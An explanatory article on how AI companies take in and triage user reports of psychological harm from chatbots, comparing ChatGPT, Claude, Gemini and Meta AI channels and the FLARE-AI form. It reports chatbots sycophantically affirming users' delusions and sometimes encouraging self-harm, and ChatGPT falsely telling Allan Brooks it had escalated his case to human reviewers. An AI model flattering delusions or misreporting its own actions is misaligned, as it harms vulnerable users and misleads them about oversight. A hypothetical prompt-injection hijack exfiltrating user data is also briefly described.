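# How AI Companies Handle User Reports of Psychological Harm

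## Reports of psychological harm and how they differ from security reports

A psychological harm report is a message to an AI company about a chatbot conversation that left someone deluded, distressed, dependent or feeling manipulated. The chatbot may be OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or a role-play character on Character.AI. All of them run on large language models, programs that learn to generate replies by training on large amounts of text. People can send a report through several intake channels, such as a rating button, a web form, a support desk or an executive's email address.

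Reports of psychological harm fit poorly into the routine AI companies use for security reports, in which a researcher describes a technical weakness and how an attacker could use it. Companies already had this routine when press coverage of serious harm cases spread in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 reports of such weaknesses between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

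### Two reports

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can take over ChatGPT's agent, which acts on websites for its user, and make it send the user's private data to a stranger. The researcher's report contains the hidden text, the steps and the result. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding such problems, and a hijack like this qualifies if it works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers can reproduce the attack, block it and then run it again to test the fix.

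OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, was using ChatGPT for help with writing projects in early April 2025. Soon she was spending more than ten hours a day with the chatbot, which called itself Solara and wrote that she was living in "spiral time". Small believes in past lives but says that she never asked for role play. She asked repeatedly whether the story was real, and ChatGPT kept replying that it was. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) recounts that one evening that April she went to the beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer named Aven, but nobody came.

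The vocabulary for both cases comes largely from security and safety engineering. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not the policy is written down. A vulnerability is a flaw, usually a security one, that an attacker could exploit. An incident is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. The researcher has found a vulnerability, perhaps before any incident, while Small lived through an incident and can only guess at the flaw. The reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed has questions near the start about whether the flaw has already harmed anyone and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The researcher would answer that the flaw has not harmed anyone but could be misused, and Small would answer that it has caused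 harm but could not be misused.

Another medical term, "adverse event", suits Small's account. It means harm to a patient that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Staff can therefore record an adverse event without first deciding who or what was to blame, which is seldom clear in chatbot cases.

### Why harm reports are harder to handle

A chat log covering ten-hour days is long, and perhaps no single message in it breaks a rule. Researchers most often suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. They measure it in quite different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, and failure to question how a user frames a problem. Sycophancy comes partly from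 training. Companies tune their models on human feedback, and Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that users tend to reward replies they find agreeable.

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a chatbot affirms and extends a user's false beliefs. The user offers an idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user grows more convinced and takes the idea a little further in the next message. Chandra and colleagues modelled this loop and found that sycophancy can cause delusional spirals even in ideally rational users, who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

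*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives the best view of real delusional spirals. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, and had a language model label each message against a list of 28 behaviours. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy. Over a third ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas; one called an idea "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". No content rule forbids that sentence, so a user filing a content report, which flags a particular output as a possible breach of the company's rules or the law, would have no breach to flag. Some logs did contain clear breaches, such as the chatbot encouraging or facilitating self-harm in about one in ten cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts.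 But a reviewer who searched only for breaches would miss most of what happened. The percentages are rough, because the 19 volunteers are not a representative sample and the model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers.

A user who reports psychological harm may still be delusional. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through its website. Loss of insight, the inability to recognise one's own beliefs as symptoms, appeared in 22 percent of the accounts users wrote about themselves and 60 percent of those other people wrote about them. People who lack insight are unlikely to complain, so a company will probably hear too little from the users who are worst affected.

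When users do write to a company, the message may not look like a complaint. Two of the 19 users in the logs felt they had to take their discoveries to the authorities, and another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient machines. Messages from people in that state could look like scientific tips, pleas on the chatbot's behalf or threats. Other users stay loyal to the chatbot. One participant, who suspected that it had lied, wrote to it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". A user may even think that a report already exists. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had told Allan Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Brooks did complain to the company himself.

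Often someone other than the user reports the harm. Of the 185 accounts, 90 were second-hand, including 40 from parents, siblings and other first-degree relatives and 27 from partners. These accounts described far more isolation and broken relationships than users' own did, and they included all four deaths by suicide. Morrin and colleagues caution that second-hand reports may reflect the more severe or conspicuous cases. Relatives see the consequences but usually not the chat log, and the company cannot easily discuss the conversation with them because it owes the user privacy.

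What people report also depends on the questions on the form. More than half of the first-hand accounts mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9 percent of the second-hand ones, but the form for relatives had no question about diagnoses. Readers also cannot always tell from a short account what happened. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same reports agreed only moderately on whether they described delusions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). A support agent without clinical training is unlikely to judge them more reliably.

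Users tend to recognize psychological harm late. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a religious mania that nearly ended in his suicide, needed six months before he could review his logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). Such conversations can feel good at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations and their user ratings, found that users gave above-average ratings even to conversations in which the transcript showed them adopting false beliefs.

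By the time a report arrives, the company may have replaced the model. Even with the same model, the fault may not appear when staff enter the same prompt, because a chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Since OpenAI introduced memory across chats in April 2025, ChatGPT's replies can also depend on other conversations. Moore and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's exported logs mark some messages as hidden. These messages never appear on screen but can influence the reply, so a transcript copied from the screen can lack part of what shaped the answer.

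Investigators can get round some of this by replaying the conversation history instead of the prompt alone. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built 677 test histories from the transcripts of 18 users who had reported spirals, and found that newer chatbots given these histories still behaved in ways characteristic of spirals. That method requires the log, which a reporter may not want to share. It also shows a tendency across many conversations, whereas OpenAI, in its bounty programme, looks for a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps" when a flaw falls outside its listed categories. An engineer can block a line of hidden text, but sycophancy affects how a model responds across conversations, and reducing it generally means changing how the company trains the model.

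### Prior illness, cause and dependence

A company that investigates a harm report will soon have to ask whether the user was already ill, and hospital records suggest that the answer is often yes. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and seemed to have triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, yet nearly all had taken psychiatric medication before. The study covers one hospital and relies on what clinicians wrote down, without chat logs.

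Factors other than the chatbot also contribute to psychological harm. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after substance use. His chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) lists insomnia, social isolation and stimulant medication among the common background factors.

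Even a log full of encouragement does not prove that the chatbot made a user's delusions worse. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), the user's beliefs might have followed much the same course whatever the chatbot wrote, and contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative, often fails too. Existing evidence had not established whether the chatbot's replies made a difference. But staff still have reason to investigate when the user was already ill, because a chatbot that agrees with a sick person's delusions has a flaw even if the illness came first, and the company can look for that flaw in the log.

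Clinicians and researchers now broadly accept that chatbots can validate and elaborate on delusional beliefs, and that people with emerging or existing psychosis are especially at risk. Whether chatbots cause psychosis is still an open question. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Only seven dealt with psychosis, and the review describes that work as largely conceptual.

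"AI psychosis" is an informal label. The Stanford psychiatry teacher Ashleigh Golden noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) that it appears in no diagnostic manual, and *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) classed the similar term "AI-associated psychosis" as a description, not an established diagnosis. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom. But that term can also be too narrow for an intake form, since *Playing with the dials of belief* mentions cases in which compulsive use did more damage than any belief.

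Dependence has drawn more research, with 36 of the 119 articles. People who use chatbots in a dependent way also report more mental health symptoms, but this correlation doesn't show whether chatbots contribute to the distress or distressed people turn to chatbots. Researchers also haven't settled on how to measure dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) reviewed eight studies of emotional dependence and found that only three measured it as an attachment, while the others used an addiction framework. Loneliness was consistently associated with dependence. Some users also benefit. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) describes a research paper that links emotional chatbot use to both addiction-like attachment and short-term relief from loneliness. A dependent user may therefore want the company to fix the chatbot but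 also fear losing it.

### Two teams and seven steps

Two teams with similar names may receive such a report. A safety team can change a model's training, tests or safeguards. A trust and safety team enforces the company's rules, mostly against users who break them, usually by removing content, warning the user or closing the account. Companies divide this work differently, but the distinction matters wherever a report about the model arrives through a form for rule-breaking. Small broke no rule, so a reviewer who checks her log for violations may correctly find none and close the case, and no one who works on the model will learn of it. To prevent this, the reviewer has to recognise that the problem lies in the model's behaviour and escalate the report, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise.

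A report that goes all the way passes through seven steps.

1. Noticing: the user, or someone close to the user, connects the harm with the chatbot.
2. Filing: that person finds an intake channel and sends an account, with or without the log.
3. Acknowledgement: the company confirms that it has the report. A reporter in crisis needs help at this point, before anyone has judged the claim.
4. Triage: staff sort the report by urgency, evidence and likely cause, and decide who handles it.
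5. Investigation: someone with access to the log and the model works out what happened and whether it still happens.
6. Change: the safety team alters training, tests or safeguards, or records why it will not.
7. Reply: the company tells the reporter what it found and did.

Longpre and colleagues, writing about AI flaws of every kind, conclude that reporting fails because people do not make reports, the reports lack critical information, or they never reach the relevant parties. The first two failures occur before the company has done anything, and the third is usually a triage problem. The company's final reply also matters more in a harm case. A security researcher can rerun the old attack to see whether it still works, but a user like Small would have to go back into the conversation to find out.

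## The reporting channels each company offers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all let users report a chatbot's reply, but none names psychological harm as a category in its reporting instructions. A user who feels manipulated has to choose a label meant for other problems, such as unsafe content or a breach of the company's terms. Security researchers have separate channels, where companies ask for different information and sometimes pay for it.

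### ChatGPT

The shortest way to report a ChatGPT reply starts with the thumbs-down icon under it. As of July 2026, OpenAI instructs users to tap the icon, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follow the prompts. The steps are the same on the website and in the phone apps. OpenAI doesn't list the options that come after "Safety or Legal concern". It describes the procedure as a way to report content that may violate its terms of use or the law.

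Micky Small would have had trouble with this menu. The thumbs-down icon applies to a single message, but the story that sent her to the beach had built up over many long sessions. "Safety or Legal concern" is the label she would most likely have chosen, but she had no legal complaint and may not have thought of a false love story as a safety matter. She could just as reasonably have reported it as a wrong answer, in which case her report would have looked much like a complaint about a misquoted statistic.

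OpenAI's separate web form, *Report Content*, covers "potential policy violations or illegal content". OpenAI asks for links to the content where available, which suits a public post better than a private chat. It also asks anyone who thinks the content is illegal to explain why in detail and, whenever possible, name the specific law. Before submitting the form, the person reporting attests that their information is truthful, accurate and complete.

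The form's list of reasons would help some users. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the form in September 2025, the reasons included "Violence and self-harm", with "Suicide and self-harm" and "Eating disorders" below it, according to the group's report *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone whom ChatGPT had encouraged to starve could choose "Eating disorders". Neither of the two narrower labels fits Small, who would have to work out which policy the chatbot had violated.

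The actions OpenAI can take on an accepted report also reflect the focus on rule-breaking. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists the possible enforcement actions: closing or limiting accounts, warning users, stopping people from sharing content, blocking search results, hiding custom versions of ChatGPT, and removing forum posts. These measures suit cases where one person publishes something and another sees it. None of them changes how the model behaves, and in a private conversation with ChatGPT, the only account OpenAI could restrict is the reporter's own.

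Some reports may go further than that list suggests. OpenAI notes that its Model Quality team may review reported web domains "and other content" and apply filters or other mitigations. It says this is meant to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources, but Small's trouble did not come from a bad source. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, updated in July 2026, promises to investigate reports of harmful content and to help prevent such content from reaching other users. What counts as harmful again depends on OpenAI's policies. Its list of content that British law treats as harmful to children includes material promoting suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but has no entry for delusions or emotional dependence.

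OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports made through its web form and to tell reporters, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action. For the UK, it aims to finish reviews within 10 business days and follows up only if it needs more information or has more to share. OpenAI could therefore keep these promises while sending a reporter only an acknowledgement.

Relatives have one clear way to report a ChatGPT conversation, which is through a shared link. Users can create a link to a conversation, and anyone who opens it can report the conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. The relative needs the user to send the link, though, and a user who believes the chatbot and sees nothing wrong is unlikely to do so. OpenAI also accepts reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that it recognises by agreement or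 because the law requires it. It reviews their reports against the same terms and policies as everyone else's, so a support group with this status would still need to point to a violation.

A user with no violation to report can contact customer support and describe the problem in their own words. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs European users to an AI chat interface in the help centre and also gives a telephone number. A drawback of the AI chat is that users who have just been misled by a chatbot must start by explaining the problem to another chatbot.

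OpenAI also has complaint forms for particular countries, whose names could easily mislead a distressed user. The UK form handles only complaints that OpenAI has failed to comply with the country's Online Safety Act. The Australian form has the same limit and also asks users to name the specific law where possible. The page that introduces it, *The Australian Online Safety Act*, gives phone numbers for two counselling services, Lifeline Australia and Kids Helpline, which people in crisis can call without waiting for OpenAI to decide on their complaint.

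### Claude, Gemini and Meta AI

Anthropic's wording covers psychological harm more easily. In its usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, the company invites users to report outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased or harmful". They can write to Anthropic's user-safety email address or use Claude's thumbs-down button, which the policy calls "report issues". Small could have used this route without identifying a breach. However, a contact page from September 2025 describes the same inbox as the place for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses", and a user reading it might conclude that Anthropic mainly wanted to hear about errors and offensive content.

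As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* says that people who email about a safety issue should include enough detail for staff to replicate it. For a delusional spiral, that could mean including most of the conversation. Anthropic could make reporting easier by asking users for permission to look up the log, since they may not know which parts matter.

Anthropic also has a web form for content that a reporter thinks violates its policies or local laws and "should be removed or restricted". Members of the public can use it, including users' relatives. But removing a private conversation does little about harm it has already caused. Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, and OpenAI warns that it may act against similar misuse. Companies need some defence against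 spam, but a person in a manic episode may also write many times and make claims that look absurd, so a reviewer who applied the rule mechanically could cut off someone who needed help.

Google makes it easier to supply the evidence. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, as of April 2026, the user clicks "Bad response" below a reply and can then select a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment. Google automatically attaches the associated conversation and also collects personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. This gives the reviewer much of the context that a single screenshot would lack, but the user may disclose more than they realise.

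Gemini has two other reporting routes. A user can select "Report a problem" from the Help menu, write a description and add a screenshot. For legal complaints, the user clicks "More" below a response, then "Report legal issue", and picks a reason. The Help menu route doesn't require a category and may suit someone like Small better than the rating button, because she could describe the whole experience.

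Users must sign in to rate a response or report a problem, which largely excludes relatives who do not have access to the account. Students on school accounts and some workplace users cannot add comments. Google says that specially trained teams review the feedback, but it does not promise a reply. It also says that it keeps reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. This protects privacy but may make it harder for staff to answer the reporter later or to check whether the same person has run into trouble again.

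In its office software, Google uses a different label, "Report abuse", and gives spam, fraud and illegal content as examples. The report includes any documents and emails that Gemini used as context. An employee who used this form to report becoming dependent on the chatbot would be describing their own mental state under a heading that suggests someone else's misconduct, and would also be sending any work documents Gemini had used.

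Meta gives users the least guidance. It tells users of the Meta AI website that they can click "Like" or "Dislike" on a response, but those instructions include no separate way to report harm. Meta has other channels for narrower problems, including a form for reporting a web source that Meta AI used. On Meta's support forum, a company account called MetaStoreHelp directs people who find bugs in the app to "Settings", "Help & support" and "Submit a report", and asks for enough detail to recreate the problem.

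Meta also runs social networks where people can report messages from each other. Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger* describes a process in which the user clicks "More", then "Report", chooses a category and submits. It covers spam and breaches of the company's Community Standards. In August 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and critic of its child-safety record, doubted that such categories could work for children disturbed by a chatbot. "Which category would you use?" he asked in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*. A teenager might choose bullying or harassment, and the company would then record a fault in its model as a dispute between people.

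Parents who want to report on a teenager's behalf may have little to send. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that supervising parents can see up to 10 topics from the past seven days, but not the teenager's messages or the chatbot's answers. This protects the teenager's privacy, but a topic label doesn't show whether the chatbot gave sensible advice or fed a delusion. For privacy complaints about photos and videos, Meta generally refuses to act on a parent's request once the child is over 13, unless the child is physically or mentally unable to report. A similar exception would be useful for psychological harm, because the affected person is sometimes too ill to complain.

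The table compares the main routes at the four companies. "Not stated" means that the company's instructions for that route are silent.

| Route | Labels | Fit with psychological harm | Conversation attached | Open to non-users | Reply promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: thumbs down, "Select an issue" | "Safety or Legal concern"; later options not stated | Partial, as a safety concern | Not stated | Not stated | News of enforcement, "as appropriate" |
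| ChatGPT shared link: "Report conversation" | Harmful or offensive content and sexual abuse, among others | Partial, as harmful content | The link shows it | Yes, without signing in | News of enforcement, "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI content form | Policy violations and illegal content; in 2025 also "Violence and self-harm" | Self-harm and eating disorders | No; reporter supplies links | Not stated | Acknowledgement, then news of enforcement "as appropriate" |
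| Claude: thumbs down | "Report issues"; later options not stated | Good, as harmful output | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's user-safety email | Inaccurate, biased or harmful output | Good, as harmful output | No; reporter supplies details | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic content form | Breaches of policy or local law | Only if there is a breach | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
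| Gemini: "Bad response" | "Offensive / Unsafe", among others | Partial, as unsafe | Yes | No; sign-in required | Not stated |
| Gemini: "Report a problem" | None; free text | Open | Yes | No; sign-in required | Not stated |
| Meta AI website: "Dislike" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Security channels and the FLARE-AI survey

OpenAI treats security reports with more urgency than content reports. In *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, a form for requesting model documents or making copyright complaints, OpenAI also asks anyone with a security issue or incident to notify it "immediately" by encrypted report. Its instructions for content reports contain no similar request.

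*FLARE-AI*, published by Longpre and colleagues in June 2026, has the best comparison of such channels. It surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, four of which belong to AI developers. The others include CERT and CISA, which coordinate responses to security problems, public collections of AI failures such as the AI Incident Database, and a reporting framework from the intergovernmental OECD that does not yet have a public form.

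Three of the four developer channels accept only reports of vulnerabilities. The survey classes the fourth, OpenAI's content form, as a channel for safety incidents. Google's programme accepts only three of the four categories of prompt attack that Google distinguishes, and content violations go to other channels.

| Developer channel | Accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Path to public disclosure | Shares or coordinates reports |
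|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No | No |

Of the 12 systems, three allow anonymous reports, nine have a path to public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's content form is the only one that has none of these features. It also collects the fewest kinds of information, 8 compared with 21 in the OECD framework.

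Some of these differences don't count against OpenAI. Someone describing a breakdown will usually want the report to stay confidential, as OpenAI promises it will. Public disclosure suits security researchers, who want credit and whose warnings help other companies. Anonymity is harder to judge, because it could encourage reports from people who are ashamed of what happened but would prevent the company from asking for the chat log or checking on the reporter. The lack of coordination is more clearly a problem, because other chatbots may show the same tendency. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness.

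Reporting forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Even long forms can omit details that engineers need. Developers told the researchers that they want to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Laypeople seldom know which version they were using, but the company could fill in this field from account records.

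Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Many of the AI researchers that Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary users probably know less, because they have no professional reason to look for them.

### FLARE-AI's own form

To address these problems, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers and three from bug bounty platforms. People who file reports wanted a short form, but those who receive them wanted more detail, so the form has six required fields and can show up to 30 in total, depending on earlier answers.

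Academic researchers pointed out that sycophancy might look minor in one person's conversation but be severe across millions of users, so the form now has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society.

Small could easily answer the opening questions, which include the two about harm and misuse and one about whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers would take her to the branch for real-world incidents, which skips the questions about attackers. She could then name ChatGPT, choose "unknown" for details she lacked, and select "Psychological" as the type of impact. This opens a list of more specific harms, including "Harassment/abuse/intimidation". Optional fields let her upload files, explain each one, and give a session identifier so that OpenAI could find the log. She would not have to claim that anyone had broken a rule. The researchers changed the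 label "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the old wording seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

The last part of the form would serve her less well. She could download her report as a machine-readable file or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and public databases. To choose sensibly, she would need to understand what each recipient does with an account of her private life. Longpre and colleagues describe some protections, such as automatic scanning for personal information and a rule that incident databases receive only public information while developers get the full details. Scanning can remove a name or an address, but it is less likely to catch details of her life that a friend or employer could recognise.

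The researchers did not test the form on people in her position either. The trial users were security researchers, who reported flaws they had found earlier. The organisations consulted included Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, but no clinical body or support group for people harmed by chatbots. Some academics consulted could not tell whether the form was for everyday users or experts, so the researchers designed it for both, with definitions that appear when the user hovers over a technical term. The definitions make the form easier to read, but a frightened person may still find it hard to describe what happened as a flaw in a system.

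The form could accommodate such a person with a fairly small change. It already stops the normal submission when a reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, and directs them to the proper authorities. A similar branch could show crisis lines to anyone who selects psychological harm, then let them continue. It could also ask whether the reporter is the affected user or a relative.

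Wider use of FLARE-AI depends on the recipients of its reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. But a company that receives a report has no duty to answer, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Bug bounties

Longpre and colleagues review AI bug bounties at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which lists psychological harm among its targets. Google's covers attacks on privacy and security, including attempts to extract a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic's model safety bounty was open only to invited researchers. Bounties frequently exclude problems with content, and many also exclude social harms such as bias and misinformation. Anthropic also has a public form for reporting jailbreaks,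 which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It wants only "universal" jailbreaks there, ones that work consistently across many harmful questions, and only if they concern biological threats.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has the broadest scope, because it can consider flaws outside its listed categories. A report like Small's would probably still fail its requirement for discrete remediation steps. A researcher might do better by isolating one cause, such as showing that a particular memory feature makes ChatGPT much more likely to affirm a delusion and that switching it off solves the problem. That would take a skilled tester and many test conversations. A bounty could therefore reward research into psychological harm, but people who suffer that harm would still need a separate channel for reporting it.

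Bounties have covered social harms before. Twitter offered rewards for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and Queer in AI ran a bounty for harms to queer people. A 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference, addressed the problem that a model may misbehave only some of the time. Participants received a description of what the model should do, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The same method would suit sycophancy, since a tester could show how often a model affirms false beliefs without having to find one message that breaks a rule. Companies would need to pay for careful measurement and accept fixes that make the behavior less frequent but don't eliminate it.

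### The case for general-purpose forms

A company has good reasons to avoid a form headed "psychological harm". Users would have to diagnose themselves before reporting, and those who lack insight into their delusions would never choose it. Some would worry about having a mental health complaint attached to their account. With a general form, staff classify the report and can compare it with others. Users also don't have to choose between several channels, which even AI researchers find confusing.

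General forms can also collect reports of harms that nobody has named yet. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it invited feedback on harmful outputs "in real-world, non-adversarial conditions" and on "novel risks" (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024, *Constraining Participation*). It also ran a contest for such reports, with $500 in credits for the winners. No company would have thought to list "delusional spiral" as a reporting category then, but a free-text box could still have collected the first cases.

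Short forms probably also bring in more reports. Longpre and colleagues accept that each extra question discourages some people, and they chose a single entry point for every kind of flaw. But they add that broad intake needs more structure once the report has begun, or recipients cannot tell different problems apart. If a company accepts everything under "Safety or Legal concern" and adds no further distinctions, the reviewer has to do all the sorting.

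The design of a general channel also affects what people report. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people about ChatGPT's feedback features in May 2023 and also analyzed the interface. They concluded that the buttons encourage quick, individual comments on the model's performance and discourage discussion among users. The respondents were mostly young and nearly two-thirds were men, and OpenAI has since changed the menus. The argument still applies to a button under a single message, which asks users to rate that message and gives little sign that the company wants to hear about their experience over the past month.

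In a report covering 2024 under EU law, OpenAI called its content form "comprehensive" but described the buttons in ChatGPT more narrowly, as ways to flag items as potentially illegal or in breach of its terms.

Companies also have separate reporting channels for some specific problems. OpenAI has forms for copyright and trademark disputes, and lets users report an advertisement in ChatGPT in a few clicks without writing anything. Google has a dedicated process for people whose likeness another user has put into an AI-generated image or video without consent. These routes exist alongside the general ones, so a company could add a label for psychological harm without giving up the advantages of a broad form. A label such as "This conversation upset or misled me, or someone I know" would cover Small, a worried parent and a user who has no idea what went wrong, without containing a diagnosis.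 In *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, Béjar suggested a similarly simple change, that Meta add another button next to "bad response" so that it could see when harmful replies to children suddenly increased.

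## Answering and sorting a report

A company that receives a report has to answer the sender and classify the problem. OpenAI did both badly in May 2025, when Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, complained about a delusional spiral with ChatGPT. The case is unusually well documented because Brooks shared his chat logs with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and later sued the company.

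### Allan Brooks's complaint

On May 6, 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent more than 300 hours with the chatbot, which persuaded him that he had invented a new mathematics that could break the world's encryption. His lawyers allege that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint*, 2025). *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that the delusion ended on May 24, when Google's Gemini put the odds of such a discovery at close to zero.

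Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", according to Steven Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said that his distressed language had automatically set off a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the report's status, and ChatGPT replied that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". It also listed the problems it had supposedly reported, including psychological harm and "false technical validation".

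ChatGPT had made up the whole acknowledgement, including its severity rating, categories and named teams. It could not send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler recalls in Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025) that the claims were convincing enough to make him doubt what he knew, even though he had worked at OpenAI for four years. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability.

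This failure happened at the filing step, and a company can easily overlook it. Users who believe that the chatbot has passed on their complaint have no reason to contact anyone else, so the company never learns that they tried to complain. Brooks was suspicious enough to write to OpenAI himself, but other users may not be. In April 2025, a Pennsylvania user who relied on ChatGPT for emotional support during a chronic illness complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. "The bot later admitted that no humans were ever contacted", the user wrote in the complaint, which Gizmodo published. Adler also mentions a man who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police that April.

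According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, ChatGPT has also repeatedly suggested that distressed users email Kashmir Hill, a New York Times journalist. Hill was the wrong person to contact because, although she could write about their experiences, she could not change the model.

Adler recommends that companies give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly test whether it describes them honestly. A company could also train the chatbot to answer any request to report a conversation by linking to the real form and saying plainly that it cannot file the report itself. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks's conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress. OpenAI's statement did not address false claims of escalation.

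### The replies from OpenAI's support desk

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support desk to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security holes. He wrote that the experience had affected him severely and that he feared for other users, and he offered full transcripts.

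Brooks first received an automated screening message. After some back-and-forth, OpenAI sent him instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored about him. This was a triage failure, since anyone who read his whole email should have seen that he was not asking for help with a setting. Perhaps a person or a program matched the email to the nearest standard topic, because a complaint about how a chatbot treats its user can resemble a question about personality settings.

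Brooks replied that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked OpenAI to escalate it immediately to its trust and safety or legal team. OpenAI answered with another generic message, this time about hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to produce false statements, and encouraged him to give incorrect or problematic replies a thumbs-down. Support had now classed his breakdown as a factual error and ignored his explicit request for escalation. A thumbs-down would also have given OpenAI far less information than his email had.

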